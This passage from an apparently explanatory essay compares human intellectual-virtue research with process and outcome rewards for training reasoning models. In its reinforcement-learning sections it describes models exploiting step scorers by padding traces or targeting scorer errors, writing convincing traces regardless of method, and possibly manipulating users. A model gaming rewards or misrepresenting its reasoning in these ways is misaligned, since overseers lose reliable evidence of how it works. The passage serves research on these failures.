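All the available methods for judgements like that use known outcomes at some point. Carlsmith suggests training a model on physics problems at the first level of difficulty and testing it on the second, as evidence of how it would do at a third level that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but novices can't, so that the experts' verdicts show whether a method helps the novices. They also suggest research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ends, so that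 the evaluators know the answers but the model doesn't.

These tests can show that a standard is bad and give some support to a good one, but they can't show directly that a standard works on tasks nobody can check. Suppose a developer measures the 80% and 20% rates on checkable tasks, but on uncheckable ones the shortcut produces a sound-looking trace 60% of the time. One such trace then raises the odds to only 4 to 3, and expected accuracy to about 76%. The developer, still using the old rates, would report 86% and have no results to correct that figure. Training could cause this kind of change, because a model rewarded for convincing traces may learn to write them whatever method it uses.

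A developer can simulate the step from checkable to uncheckable work. She could measure the rates on easy problems, use them to predict accuracy on hard problems whose answers she has set aside, and compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions fail, she has good reason not to trust the standard on anything harder. If they succeed, the standard has worked across one increase in difficulty, but using it on uncheckable work still means assuming that it will work across another. That assumption is easier to defend if she also has evidence, perhaps from inside the model, that the model uses the same algorithm for both kinds of problem.

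## Psychological studies of intellectual habits in people

Judging reasoners by their habits is useful only if those habits last from one occasion to the next. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades, and some philosophers think the results are strong evidence against virtue responsibilism.

Mark Alfano (2012), in *Expanding The Situationist Challenge To Responsibilist Virtue Epistemology*, presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

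- Many people know quite a lot.
- Knowledge is true belief that a person acquires and keeps by exercising intellectual virtue.
- Most people do not have the intellectual virtues that responsibilists describe.

Alfano defends the third claim with experiments in which trivial features of a situation change how well people think. Anyone who accepts this claim and also thinks that people know a lot has to give up the second claim, a theory of knowledge. The third claim also matters to people who hold no such theory and only want to know whether anyone is careful or open-minded.

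### The candle and the lines

In one of these experiments, participants get a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the candle to a corkboard so that it won't drip. They can solve this by emptying the box, tacking it to the board and standing the candle in it. *Positive Affect and Creative Problem Solving* reports that people who had just watched a funny film solved this more often than people who had watched a control film or no film. In a 1987 paper by Alice Isen, Kimberly Daubman and Gary Nowicki, 75% solved it after a comedy, 20% after a neutral film and 13% after no film. Alfano infers that many people are creative only when something has cheered them up.

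On intellectual courage, Alfano relies mainly on Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s. Participants said which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after hearing other people in the room answer. The others were working for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that people on their own made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their answers. A single opponent had almost no effect, while three had nearly as much effect as a larger group. Alfano concludes that people are at best intellectually courageous unless at least three others unanimously disagree with them.

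Both experiments show that a situation can change how well a group does on average. The people who do best in one situation may still do best in another, so this finding is compatible with stable differences between people. In the candle experiment, each person attempted the problem once, so the results can't show whether anyone was consistently more creative than anyone else.

Asch tested people repeatedly, and Axtell (2017), in *Thinking Twice about Virtue and Vice*, criticizes Alfano for omitting Asch's findings. About a quarter of the participants never agreed with a wrong majority, some agreed nearly every time, and individuals mostly kept to the pattern they started with. Stanley Milgram later ran a similar experiment with French and Norwegian students. Only 1% of the French but 12% of the Norwegians conformed on all 16 critical trials, while 41% of the French and 25% of the Norwegians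 showed strong independence. A 1996 analysis of 133 studies from 17 countries found that cultural values affected conformity more than the size of the majority did, and that conformity in the United States had declined since Asch's time. Axtell thinks that if upbringing can dispose people to respond differently to the same situation, it should be possible to cultivate intellectual character.

This is a good reply to the claim that everyone yields to the situation. It is weaker evidence for intellectual courage in general, because Asch's trials were nearly identical. A woman who stands firm about the length of a line may still keep quiet when her professor makes a mistake. Axtell himself quotes the psychologist Blaine Fowers, who says evidence for a character strength must show differences between people, consistency over time and consistency across situations. Asch's results support the first,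 and the second only over a short period.

### What the replies save

Nathan King, Christian Miller and John Turri pointed out a gap in Alfano's argument. Zagzebski defines knowledge as true belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue, and she holds that someone can perform such an act without having the virtue itself. So people could know a great deal even if hardly anyone had intellectual virtues.

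In a later essay in *Epistemic Situationism*, Alfano accepts that he had skipped a step but asks where these acts would come from. If most people are open-minded only in a good mood, they would have to be in one whenever they formed a belief, which would take remarkable luck. A good mood also wouldn't always help. Good moods seem to help people explore ideas, but people seem to remember more accurately in bad moods.

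People who lack a trait can still do what it requires much of the time, which answers Alfano's question. Someone who checks surprising claims 60% of the time is not a thorough person, but an act-first responsibilist can give her credit for each check she makes in order to get the answer right. King's reply therefore protects a good deal of knowledge. It doesn't make people more predictable, though, since her checking today is only modest evidence that she will check tomorrow.

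In *Vice Epistemology*, Cassam (2016) argues that intellectual vices are common even if virtues are rare. His example is Oliver, who believes that the American government brought down the World Trade Center with explosives. Oliver can give reasons, such as an article on a conspiracy website, but they impress him only because he is gullible about such sites and cynical about official studies. Cassam finds it hard to believe that a small change in Oliver's surroundings, such as a nicer smell in the room, would change his mind.

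Oliver is fictional, so Cassam turns to research by Viren Swami and colleagues. They found that the best predictor of belief in one conspiracy theory was belief in others. This may be due to a gullible way of thinking, but it could also be because people who distrust the government read the same websites. A second study is more informative because the researchers invented a conspiracy theory about the success of the energy drink Red Bull in Austria, so participants could not have read about it elsewhere. Those who believed it also tended to believe in paranormal phenomena. Swami and colleagues suggest that similar styles of thinking underlie both, but they inferred the styles from the beliefs and did not observe how participants investigated anything.

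Alfano has since become more cautious about his own evidence. Psychologists have repeated many famous experiments and often found smaller effects or none. He says that the effects of group pressure have held up, though they are weaker than they first seemed, while the effects of mood are harder to reproduce. He therefore suggests suspending judgement for now about both responsibilism and his challenge to it. Lee, Kenworthy and Paulus (2022), in *Effects of positive affect and humor on divergent thinking*, found that people put in a positive mood performed better on a creative task than people in a neutral mood. But having more or better ideas is only one part of good inquiry, and the result doesn't show that cheerful people check their work more carefully.

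In *Epistemic Situationism*, a review of an essay collection with the same title, Doris and Amaya (2018) say that most philosophers in the debate now accept that thinking varies a lot with the situation but disagree about what follows. In one of the essays, Ernest Sosa compares intellectual competence to driving. Bad weather and heavy traffic unsettle good drivers, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody can drive. Doris and Amaya agree, but they wonder whether a thinker can take credit for a success that depended on conditions she never knew she needed. They also note that the idea of a safe driver is still useful for setting insurance premiums. An insurer can identify safe drivers from years of driving, but wouldn't expect to learn much from one trip.

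### One occasion and many

Psychologists have also found limited consistency in behaviour in general. At an American summer camp, Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright recorded how children responded to situations such as teasing from other children or praise from an adult. The consistency of their responses ranged from 0.19 for friendliness to 0.47 for verbal aggression, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Alfano notes that these figures are higher than many earlier ones but far too low to predict what a particular child will do next.

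Seymour Epstein argued in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that single acts are poor measurements. When he had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks, one day's records predicted another's poorly, but averages over about two weeks were often very stable. William Fleeson found a similar pattern in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), after asking people several times a day how they were behaving. Over two or three weeks, the typical person showed nearly every level of every trait, such as from very quiet to very outgoing, but the differences between people's averages were almost perfectly stable.

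A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910 explains how both findings can be true. Suppose that the correlation between any two single episodes is *r*. Then the reliability of an average over *k* episodes is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Reliability here means the correlation we should expect between this average and the average of another *k* episodes of the same kind.

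The derivation starts by treating what a person does in one episode as the sum of a lasting tendency and a disturbance specific to that episode. If the total variance between people is set to 1, the tendency accounts for *r* of it and the disturbances for 1 − *r*. Averaging over *k* episodes leaves the tendency unchanged, but the disturbances partly cancel, so their variance falls to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The tendency's share of the remaining variance is *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to the formula above.

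With a correlation of only 0.2 between single episodes, ten episodes give

(10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 2 / 2.8 = 0.71,

and forty give 8 / 8.8 = 0.91. The last column below comes from the same assumptions and gives the correlation between a person's average and their very next episode.

| Episodes averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the next single episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
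| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Epstein and Alfano can therefore both be right. Forty observations identify quite accurately who tends to be careful, but even a perfect measure of that tendency would leave unexplained about 80% of the variation in how careful people are in the next episode. A record of carefulness is a good reason to choose someone for a job that involves many decisions, but a much weaker reason to skip checking any one of them.

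The formula assumes that every episode reflects the same tendency to the same degree, that the tendency doesn't change, and that the disturbances are independent of one another. Moods are an obvious threat to independence. Suppose a psychologist observes forty episodes in one day and again finds a correlation of 0.2, but half of this comes from lasting character and half from the mood each person happens to be in that day. The formula still gives 0.91, and that is what she would find if she compared the day's average with forty more episodes from the same day. The correlation with an average from another day would be only

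0.1 / (0.2 + 0.8/40) = 0.1 / 0.22 = 0.45.

A psychologist who has observed people's intellectual habits on only one day would learn little more from additional episodes from that day. She would need to observe them on different days and in different places. Anyone measuring a model's habits has the same problem if all the test prompts are alike.

A reliable average can also be a bad one, since someone who is careless every time will have a very stable score. Alfano adds that some virtues require near-perfect consistency. He says that a person who is thorough in 80% of her inquiries is hardly thorough, and he puts open-mindedness in the same group. Carter and Gordon, in *Openmindedness and Truth*, agree about thoroughness but see no reason to demand so much of open-mindedness. What counts as a good rate depends on the activity. Ted Williams, arguably the best hitter in baseball history, had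 a lifetime average of .344. A good rate presumably also depends on how much harm a lapse does. A historian who fairly considers 80% of the objections to her theory is doing rather well, but a pharmacist who checks 80% of drug combinations leaves one in five unchecked.

### Whether open-mindedness leads to truth

None of this shows that people with good intellectual habits hold more true beliefs. Personality questionnaires don't help much because, as Alfano puts it, an open person counts as open whether talking with Socrates or with a sophist.

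Carter and Gordon doubt that open-mindedness has any simple connection with truth. If most of someone's beliefs about physics are true, dogmatism protects them and open-mindedness puts them at risk, but if most are false, the open-minded person is better off. Surroundings also matter, because where nearly everyone tells the truth, a person who believes whatever she hears will do as well as an open-minded one who stops to consider it.

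An open-minded person may not give up beliefs at random. Suppose objections lead her to abandon half of her false beliefs but only a tenth of her true ones. If she starts with 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones, she loses 9 true beliefs and 5 false ones. If she starts with 30 true and 70 false, she loses 3 true and 35 false. In the first case, she ends up with fewer true beliefs than a dogmatist who keeps everything, but about 94% of her remaining beliefs are true, compared with the dogmatist's 90%. So even when her judgement is good, whether she gains depends on how many of her beliefs were true at the start and how much avoiding errors matters compared with keeping truths.

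She may also lack good judgement. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood describe a philosophy student who becomes a Platonist, a sceptic, a Kantian and several other things during a sixteen-week course, because each new theory persuades her to drop the last. She is willing to consider any idea but can't judge which ideas are better supported. Müller (2021), in *The Epistemic Good of Epistemic Responsibilist Virtues*, holds that effective inquiry as a whole leads to truth, and that it takes skills, working faculties and relevant evidence as well as virtues. On this view, a virtue can be generally useful without making every person who has it more accurate.

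### Evidence from forecasting

Researchers can use forecasting to measure the connection between intellectual habits and accuracy, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers did this in *The Role of Actively Open-minded Thinking in Information Acquisition, Accuracy, and Calibration* (2013). Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to change one's mind because of it. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks people how much they agree with, for instance, the idea that one should consider evidence against one's beliefs.

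In three studies, participants estimated or predicted uncertain quantities, with varying control over how much information they could collect first. The researchers measured actively open-minded thinking, grit, enjoyment of thinking, and the tendency to hold out for the best option. Only actively open-minded thinking predicted performance. People who scored higher on it collected more information, and those who collected more information did better. This possible mechanism fits Carter and Gordon's doubts, since more information should help only if the available information is good.

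Mellers and colleagues (2015) studied a much harder task in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Over two years of a four-year tournament, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in world politics. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. For an event that occurs, a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. Differences in skill between forecasters were quite consistent over time, as one would expect from averages over many questions.

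Several characteristics predicted accuracy, some better than others. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that someone in the top half on that measure is also in the top half for accuracy, assuming both follow a bell curve. If the two were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of top-half accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking (questionnaire) | 0.10 | 53% |
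| Abstract reasoning (a test with visual patterns) | 0.23 | 57% |
| How often the forecaster revised forecasts | 0.49 | 66% |

People's behavior predicted their accuracy much better than their stated views about good thinking did. The questionnaire is an imperfect measure, so its observed correlation with accuracy, 0.10, understates the true one, but probably not by much. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.64 and the accuracy scores 0.81, the corrected correlation would be 0.10 / √(0.64 × 0.81), or about 0.14.

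The third correlation, between frequent revision and accuracy, needs care because each forecast counted until its author changed it, so people who revised often were usually scored on forecasts that reflected more recent news. Revising often may be a sign of open-mindedness or of having more free time. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020), in *Small Steps to Accuracy*, used four years of tournament data to study how people revised as well as how often. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while weaker ones tended to repeat their first judgement or make rare, large changes. Those who revised often also scored higher on open-mindedness and read more.

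### From correlation to cause

These findings are mostly correlations between people, but a developer or teacher who wants to encourage a habit needs to know whether it causes greater accuracy. Intelligent people might be both more open-minded and more accurate, for example, even if open-mindedness does nothing to improve accuracy. Researchers can adjust for intelligence, but only as well as their tests measure it, and how much each person cares about the tournament is harder to measure. Haran and colleagues' finding about information has the same weakness, because people who care more may both read more and think harder about what they read.

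The tournament's organisers avoided this problem by randomly assigning forecasters to training. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training in reasoning about probability improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. Because assignment was random, differences in intelligence or enthusiasm are unlikely to explain the gain. Atanasov and colleagues found that trained forecasters made smaller revisions to their forecasts, which statistically accounted for part of the benefit.

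Training can make people more accurate, but the training covered several techniques at once, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, and nobody randomly assigned forecasters to be more or less open-minded. A direct test would train one group to look for opposing evidence, then check whether they still did so months later, on new questions and without a reminder. If they did, and they forecast better than an untrained group, the training would have produced both a lasting habit and greater accuracy. To find out whether the habit led to the accuracy, the researchers could give some people in each group the same file of evidence and no chance to search further. If the habit helps by making people search, the trained group's advantage should shrink or disappear among those who received the file.

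## Training experiments that reward steps or final answers

AI researchers can run a version of this experiment by training copies of one model, each with a different reward, and comparing how the copies reason afterwards.

In this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and each attempt earns a number, its reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce attempts like the highly rewarded ones. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer:

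R_outcome = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

A process reward adds up scores for the steps. For a trace of K steps in which step j scores s_j,

R_process = s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K.

Some developers average the scores, multiply them or take the lowest one instead.

Suppose a model adds up a restaurant bill in five steps. It makes a mistake in the second step and another in the fourth that happens to cancel it, so the total is right. The outcome reward is 1. If each sound step scores 1 and each mistaken step scores 0, the process reward is 3 out of 5.

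Both rewards score one episode at a time. But training repeats this over thousands of episodes and changes the model, so either reward could give the model a new habit.

### Building a step scorer

A short program can compare a final answer with a known one. Steps are harder to check because someone first has to decide which ones are right. Developers usually train a process reward model, which scores each step, on labelled examples, and they get the labels in two main ways.

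One way to get feedback on each step is to pay people to label it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to difficult school mathematics problems from the MATH collection. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. For most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the right final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to it.

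Steps can also be scored without people. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model continue from a given step eight times and counted how many continuations reached the known answer. The step's score can be the fraction that succeeded, or it can be 1 if at least one succeeded and 0 if none did.

This second method judges a step by its outcomes, and Wang and colleagues explicitly define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A human labeller asks whether a step is right given what came before it, which is roughly what an evidentialist would ask. Sampling measures how often reasoning from that step reaches the correct answer, which is closer to what a reliabilist cares about.

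Whether a step counts as good can differ from whether it is correct. Suppose a step contains an error, but the model corrects it and reaches the right answer in 20% of continuations. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the incorrect step will usually count as good. If a step is correct but the rest of the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the correct step will usually count as bad.

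In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared scorers trained on labels from three sources: sampling, a language model that judged each step, and people. One test combined how often a scorer located the first error in a flawed solution with how often it passed a flawless one. In the other test, the researchers used each scorer to pick one of eight solutions and checked only its final answer.

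| Source of the labels | Training examples | Error-finding score (out of 100) | Correct answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The scorer trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and the worst at picking answers, though the differences in the last column are small. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better than any scorer, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. A scorer that correctly gives these solutions low marks does worse when only the final answer counts.

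They also found signs that when developers tune step scorers to pick answers, the scorers end up judging outcomes instead of steps. In four publicly available scorers, the lowest score fell on the final step, where the answer usually is, in more than 40% of solutions. As a remedy, they kept an example only if sampling and the language model judge agreed on where the error was. But developers still use answers to label steps. For example, *StepWiser* (2025) trains a step judge on labels based on verified final answers.

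### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on final answers for a task in ordinary language. The DeepMind study used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

One version of the model learned from final answers alone. It wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on the solutions with correct final answers, then repeated the cycle. Another version learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. For each test question, both versions gave their most common answer from 96 attempts. They were about equally accurate, with the first getting 23.5% of final answers wrong and the second 22.3%.

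Human raters then checked the solutions with correct answers and found at least one mistake in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitator. In one flawed solution, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and correctly answered 12. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, but the outcome-trained model did worse whether both raters had to report one (7.9% against 4.8%) or a single report was enough (31.7% against 18.0%).

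This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding steps, because the second model got no rewards. It learned by imitating human solutions, which contain hundreds of words or symbols per problem, while the first model had only a number to learn from. Uesato and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, in which they trained the second model further using a learned scorer. When the scorer was trained on human labels for each step, 3.8% of correct answers came from reasoning that contained a mistake, compared with 3.4% when it was trained only on whether final answers were right.

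The outcome scorer had apparently learned to judge steps, since its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. By contrast, a system trained to satisfy users might succeed by manipulating them.

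Lightman and colleagues tested the narrower question of which kind of scorer is better at picking correct solutions. They used a model based on GPT-4 to generate 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, then took the solution that each scorer ranked highest. The step-trained scorer's choice was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers. Majority vote was correct for 69.6%.

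The step scorer had learned mainly from wrong solutions that looked convincing, while the outcome scorer had learned from a much larger random sample. The researchers therefore ran a second, smaller comparison, in which small scorers learned from the same solutions, labelled either step by step or as a whole. Their best step scorer replaced the human labellers. The scorers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data.

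Lightman and colleagues didn't use either scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), presented it as a way to train models directly to reason in ways that people endorse, but the experiment hadn't tested that. Wang and colleagues did use a step scorer in training, to reward Mistral-7B, a small open model, after each step. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when they used a learned outcome scorer instead. On MATH it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with the outcome scorer. They measured only final answers, so their results don't show whether the steps became sounder.

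The best system in the 2022 experiment got 12.7% of GSM8K problems wrong. By early 2025, in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model a tenth of the size got 3.3% wrong by majority vote over eight attempts. The same model solved 87.1% of MATH problems, more than Lightman and colleagues had managed with 1,860 attempts from a version of GPT-4. Models also now write much longer traces, with false starts and corrections. A labeller who stops at the first mistake cannot credit a model for correcting it.

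### Outcome rewards at scale

Developers later trained the leading reasoning models mainly on outcomes. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its reasons in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a model, R1-Zero, using a reward with two equally weighted parts. One part was for a correct answer, which a program checked against the known result or by running test cases on code. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. Neither part depended on the quality of the reasoning.

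During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With majority voting it reached 86.7%.

DeepSeek avoided learned scorers for reasoning tasks, whether they judged steps or answers. Its researchers had found that models learn to exploit such scorers in long training runs, and retraining the scorers to keep up is expensive. They had also tried process rewards early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, gives two further reasons, that steps are hard to define in general reasoning and that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also suspected that human ideas of good reasoning might keep a model from finding better ways to reason.

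Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that programs can check huge numbers of mathematical answers or pieces of code without anyone reading the attempts. A learned scorer also works at this scale, but its scores are only a proxy for what developers want.

DeepSeek did eventually reward one feature of the reasoning traces, keeping to one language. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, so the company added this reward when training the final model, R1. The reward made the traces more readable and the model slightly less accurate.

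Step rewards have since returned, mostly for tasks in which a final answer is missing or gives too little information. A proof, for instance, has no separate final answer that a program could check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that looks for faults in a proof, and a further check on whether those faults are real. DeepSeek then rewards the proof-writing model for finding and fixing faults in its own proofs before submitting them. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases the supervision of a step scorer on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, although the scorer judges proofs written in ordinary prose.

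*PRO-Step* (2026) applies step scoring to systems that look things up, rating each step for its logic and for whether the retrieved passages support it. In the pharmacy, "The file lists no interaction, so the drugs are safe together" might pass on logic but should fail on support if the model never opened the file.

### Mixing the two rewards

A developer can also combine the rewards. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for traces that ran too long. They mixed it with an outcome reward in different proportions:

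R = λ × R_process + (1 − λ) × R_outcome.

After training, they checked the final answers to all 1,319 test questions and judged whether the traces were logically well formed for a selection of 45.

| Reward | Correct final answers | Sound traces |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only (λ = 1) | 63.7% | 22% |
| Mostly steps (λ = 0.9) | 61.1% | 60% |
| Half and half (λ = 0.5) | 57.4% | not reported |
| Mostly answers (λ = 0.1) | 49.3% | not reported |
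| Answers only (λ = 0) | 53.8% | 40% |

The model trained on steps alone got 64% of final answers right, against 33% for the base model. That comparison overstates the benefit of the training, because the base model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The ten-point lead over the model trained with the outcome reward is a fairer measure.

Palandye and colleagues found that only 10 of the 45 traces from the steps-only model were sound, compared with 18 for the outcome-only model and 27 for the mostly-steps mixture. These results contradict their abstract, which says that step rewards also produced more valid traces. The steps-only model may have done worse because its reward gives credit for each matching calculation, whether or not the steps fit together. Its traces were long and often self-contradictory.

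These numbers are tentative because Palandye and colleagues trained each model only once. It is surprising that giving the outcome reward a 10% share nearly tripled the number of sound traces. It is more surprising that the steps-only model had the lowest share of matching steps on the 45 questions, since its training rewarded matching steps. Variation between training runs could explain much of this.

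Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, switch between the two rewards. They start from a weakness in the algorithm DeepSeek used, which compares several attempts at the same problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 72% of the time.

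Agrawal and colleagues tested two models, and every attempt by the smaller one failed on 45.6% of MATH problems. Their method uses step scores only when all attempts at a problem fail. If some attempts are right and others wrong, only the answers count. Step scores therefore never override a verified answer, and the model still gets some guidance on problems it can't yet solve. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger.

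A developer who mainly wanted sound traces might do the reverse and count step scores only when the final answer is verified, for example by multiplying the two rewards. A correct answer would then get a higher reward if its steps were sound. But a wrong answer would get no reward even if the reasoning was good, as when a model faithfully follows a misprinted table, and the model would again learn nothing from the hardest problems.

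Adding rewards can make a model worse. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 small scoring programs and tried each one in training, alongside fixed rewards for format and correct answers. The best combination raised the trained model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.609 to 0.795. Five programs drawn at random lowered it to 0.047. The researchers chose the programs by their results on the test questions, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. The drop came from a single random draw, but it happened even though the model was still rewarded for correct answers.

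### How models exploit step scorers

Some exploits arise from how step scores are combined into a reward. Suppose a model writes five useful steps that score 0.9 each, for a total of 4.5. If it adds ten trivial but true steps at 0.99 each, the total rises to 14.4. Averaging the scores still rewards this padding, because the average rises from 0.90 to 0.96. Multiplying them discourages padding but rewards writing too few steps. The five useful steps have a product of 0.59, so the model would score higher by merging them into one vague step that scores 0.8.

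Lightman and colleagues found something like padding while collecting labels. At first they built solutions one step at a time from steps that labellers had approved. Some of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress.

Other exploits depend on the scorer's mistakes. Suppose a problem is so hard that only 1 attempt in 1,000 is right, and the scorer approves every right attempt and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will approve about eleven, of which about ten are wrong. Training on those approvals mostly teaches the model to produce whatever the scorer wrongly approves. The developer measured the 1% error rate on ordinary attempts, so it no longer applies as the model gets better at this.

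When Agrawal and colleagues rewarded a model with its combined step scores, the scores rose during training while the share of verified answers stayed flat. They also found that the scorers were less reliable on harder problems, where many correct traces got low scores.

Their own method gives some protection because it compares step scores across attempts at the same problem. If a phrase raises every score by the same amount, the model gains nothing from it, but a phrase that appears in only some attempts would still give those attempts an advantage. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further by replacing the learned scorer with exact checks that a program can run. This removes the scorer's errors, but only for the properties of a step that a program can test.

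As Uesato and colleagues noted, a model's written steps may not reflect the reasoning inside the network, so rewarding steps that look good can change what the model writes without changing how it reaches its answers.

### Better answers, sounder traces or a lasting habit

Step scoring has the strongest support as a way to get more correct answers, especially when a developer uses it to choose among finished solutions. The step scorer that Lightman and colleagues trained kept its advantage on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the model's training data. It picked a correct solution for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the outcome scorer. For this purpose, step scores only need to predict correct answers, which outcome tests can confirm, whether or not they measure good reasoning. But R1-Zero's results show that where a program can easily check answers,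 a model can improve a great deal without step rewards.

The evidence that step scoring produces sounder traces is weaker. In the 2022 experiment, people found fewer mistakes behind correct answers when the model had learned from worked solutions or from a learned scorer, but a scorer trained only on outcomes did as well as one trained on steps. In Palandye and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only steps seems to have made traces worse. A developer who rewards steps in the hope of sounder reasoning therefore needs someone to check the resulting traces independently. A high score from the scorer used in training is poor evidence of sound reasoning, because the model was trained to raise that score. These experiments can't show how often current models reach correct answers through faulty steps.

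None of these experiments tested for a lasting habit, which would require following how a model reasons across varied tasks after the rewards have stopped. Most of the tests used the same kind of problem as the training. Uesato and colleagues came closest when they gave their models algebra problems from a different collection. All the models got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, and the type of supervision made no noticeable difference. Because this comparison covered only the answers, it could have missed sounder reasoning that carried over without improving them.

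R1-Zero, which was not rewarded for its steps, shows the most suggestive sign of a new habit. As training went on, it wrote longer traces, rechecked its work and tried other approaches more often, and at one point suddenly began using the word "wait" more. Rewarding final answers can encourage checking if checking leads to more correct answers. But counting the word "wait" doesn't show how often the model found a mistake, or whether it would check a drug table as readily as an equation.

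## Expert audits of the reasoning behind correct answers

To find out how often a model reaches a correct answer through faulty steps, someone has to read the steps and judge them separately from the answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did this for physics in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. The group, based mainly at Durham University, chose 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard problems. Each question takes several steps of physical reasoning and has one exact answer, which makes lucky guesses less likely. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered every question once in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions.

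The researchers recorded whether each final answer was correct and separately labeled the first step containing a false statement, if there was one. The models got 154 answers right, but 24 of those solutions (about 16%) contained a false step.

The 16% includes solutions with any false step, even if the model later corrected it or never used it. In eight of the 24 solutions, the model made the false claim while exploring an approach, or repaired it before concluding. One model claimed that a matrix had rank one, worked out several steps later that it didn't, and reached the correct result. Seven solutions contained a false side remark that the answer didn't need. Another seven had a numerical or algebraic mistake that didn't affect the result. For example, one model put the same wrong factor into two parts of a calculation, where the two copies cancelled.

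Only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. One was on a question about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a physical model of the instrument, including whether the last of three parameters, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The AI model answered "down", reasoning that the amplitude decreases, but the amplitude is a different parameter. The answer was still correct because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency too.

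The argument is still complete if we delete the false claim about the matrix, but if we delete the claim about the amplitude, the model has given no reason for "down". The share of correct answers with faulty reasoning therefore depends on how much a false step must damage the argument before we count it as a fault.

| False steps that count | Correct answers affected | Share of 154 |
|---|---|---|
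| All of them | 24 | 16% |
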